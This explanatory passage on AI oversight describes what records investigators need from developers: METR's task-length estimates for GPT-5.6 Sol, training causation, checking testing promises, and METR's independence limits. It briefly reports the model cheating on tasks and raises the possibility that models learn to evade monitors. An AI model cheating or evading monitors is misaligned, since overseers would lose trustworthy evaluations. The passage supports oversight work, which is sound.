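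Investigators can need the developer's records even to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its unedited reasoning and to a version without safeguards. It estimated the length of the software tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

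It is harder to establish from the finished model whether training caused a behaviour. An investigator needs checkpoints from before and after the behaviour appeared, along with the training data, the rewards and someone who can explain why they changed. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, lacked the earlier training records that might have explained the agents' use of message boards. METR raised a related problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. If future models misbehave less often, they may have improved, or they may have learned during training to evade the monitors. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't determine which, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

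Access to the model hardly helps with the third question, whether the company followed its own rules. Suppose a company promises to test every model before its staff use it on internal systems. The investigator needs the date of first use, the dates and results of the tests, the checkpoint tested and the name of whoever approved the model. Most of this is in access logs and test records, and without them an investigator with the complete weights could not tell whether the test took place. If the records show that staff used the model before it was tested, the investigator also has to ask people whether someone granted an exception and who knew about it.

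Records can also show that a company's reasoning is weak without showing that its model is dangerous. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR used non-public materials to assess Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

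Outsiders can test a released model without anyone's help, but only the company can provide its internal records and access to the people who understand them. Investigators therefore depend on the company most when they check whether it kept its promises. METR acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgement about which redactions to contest. METR also left out some unflattering claims, which it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
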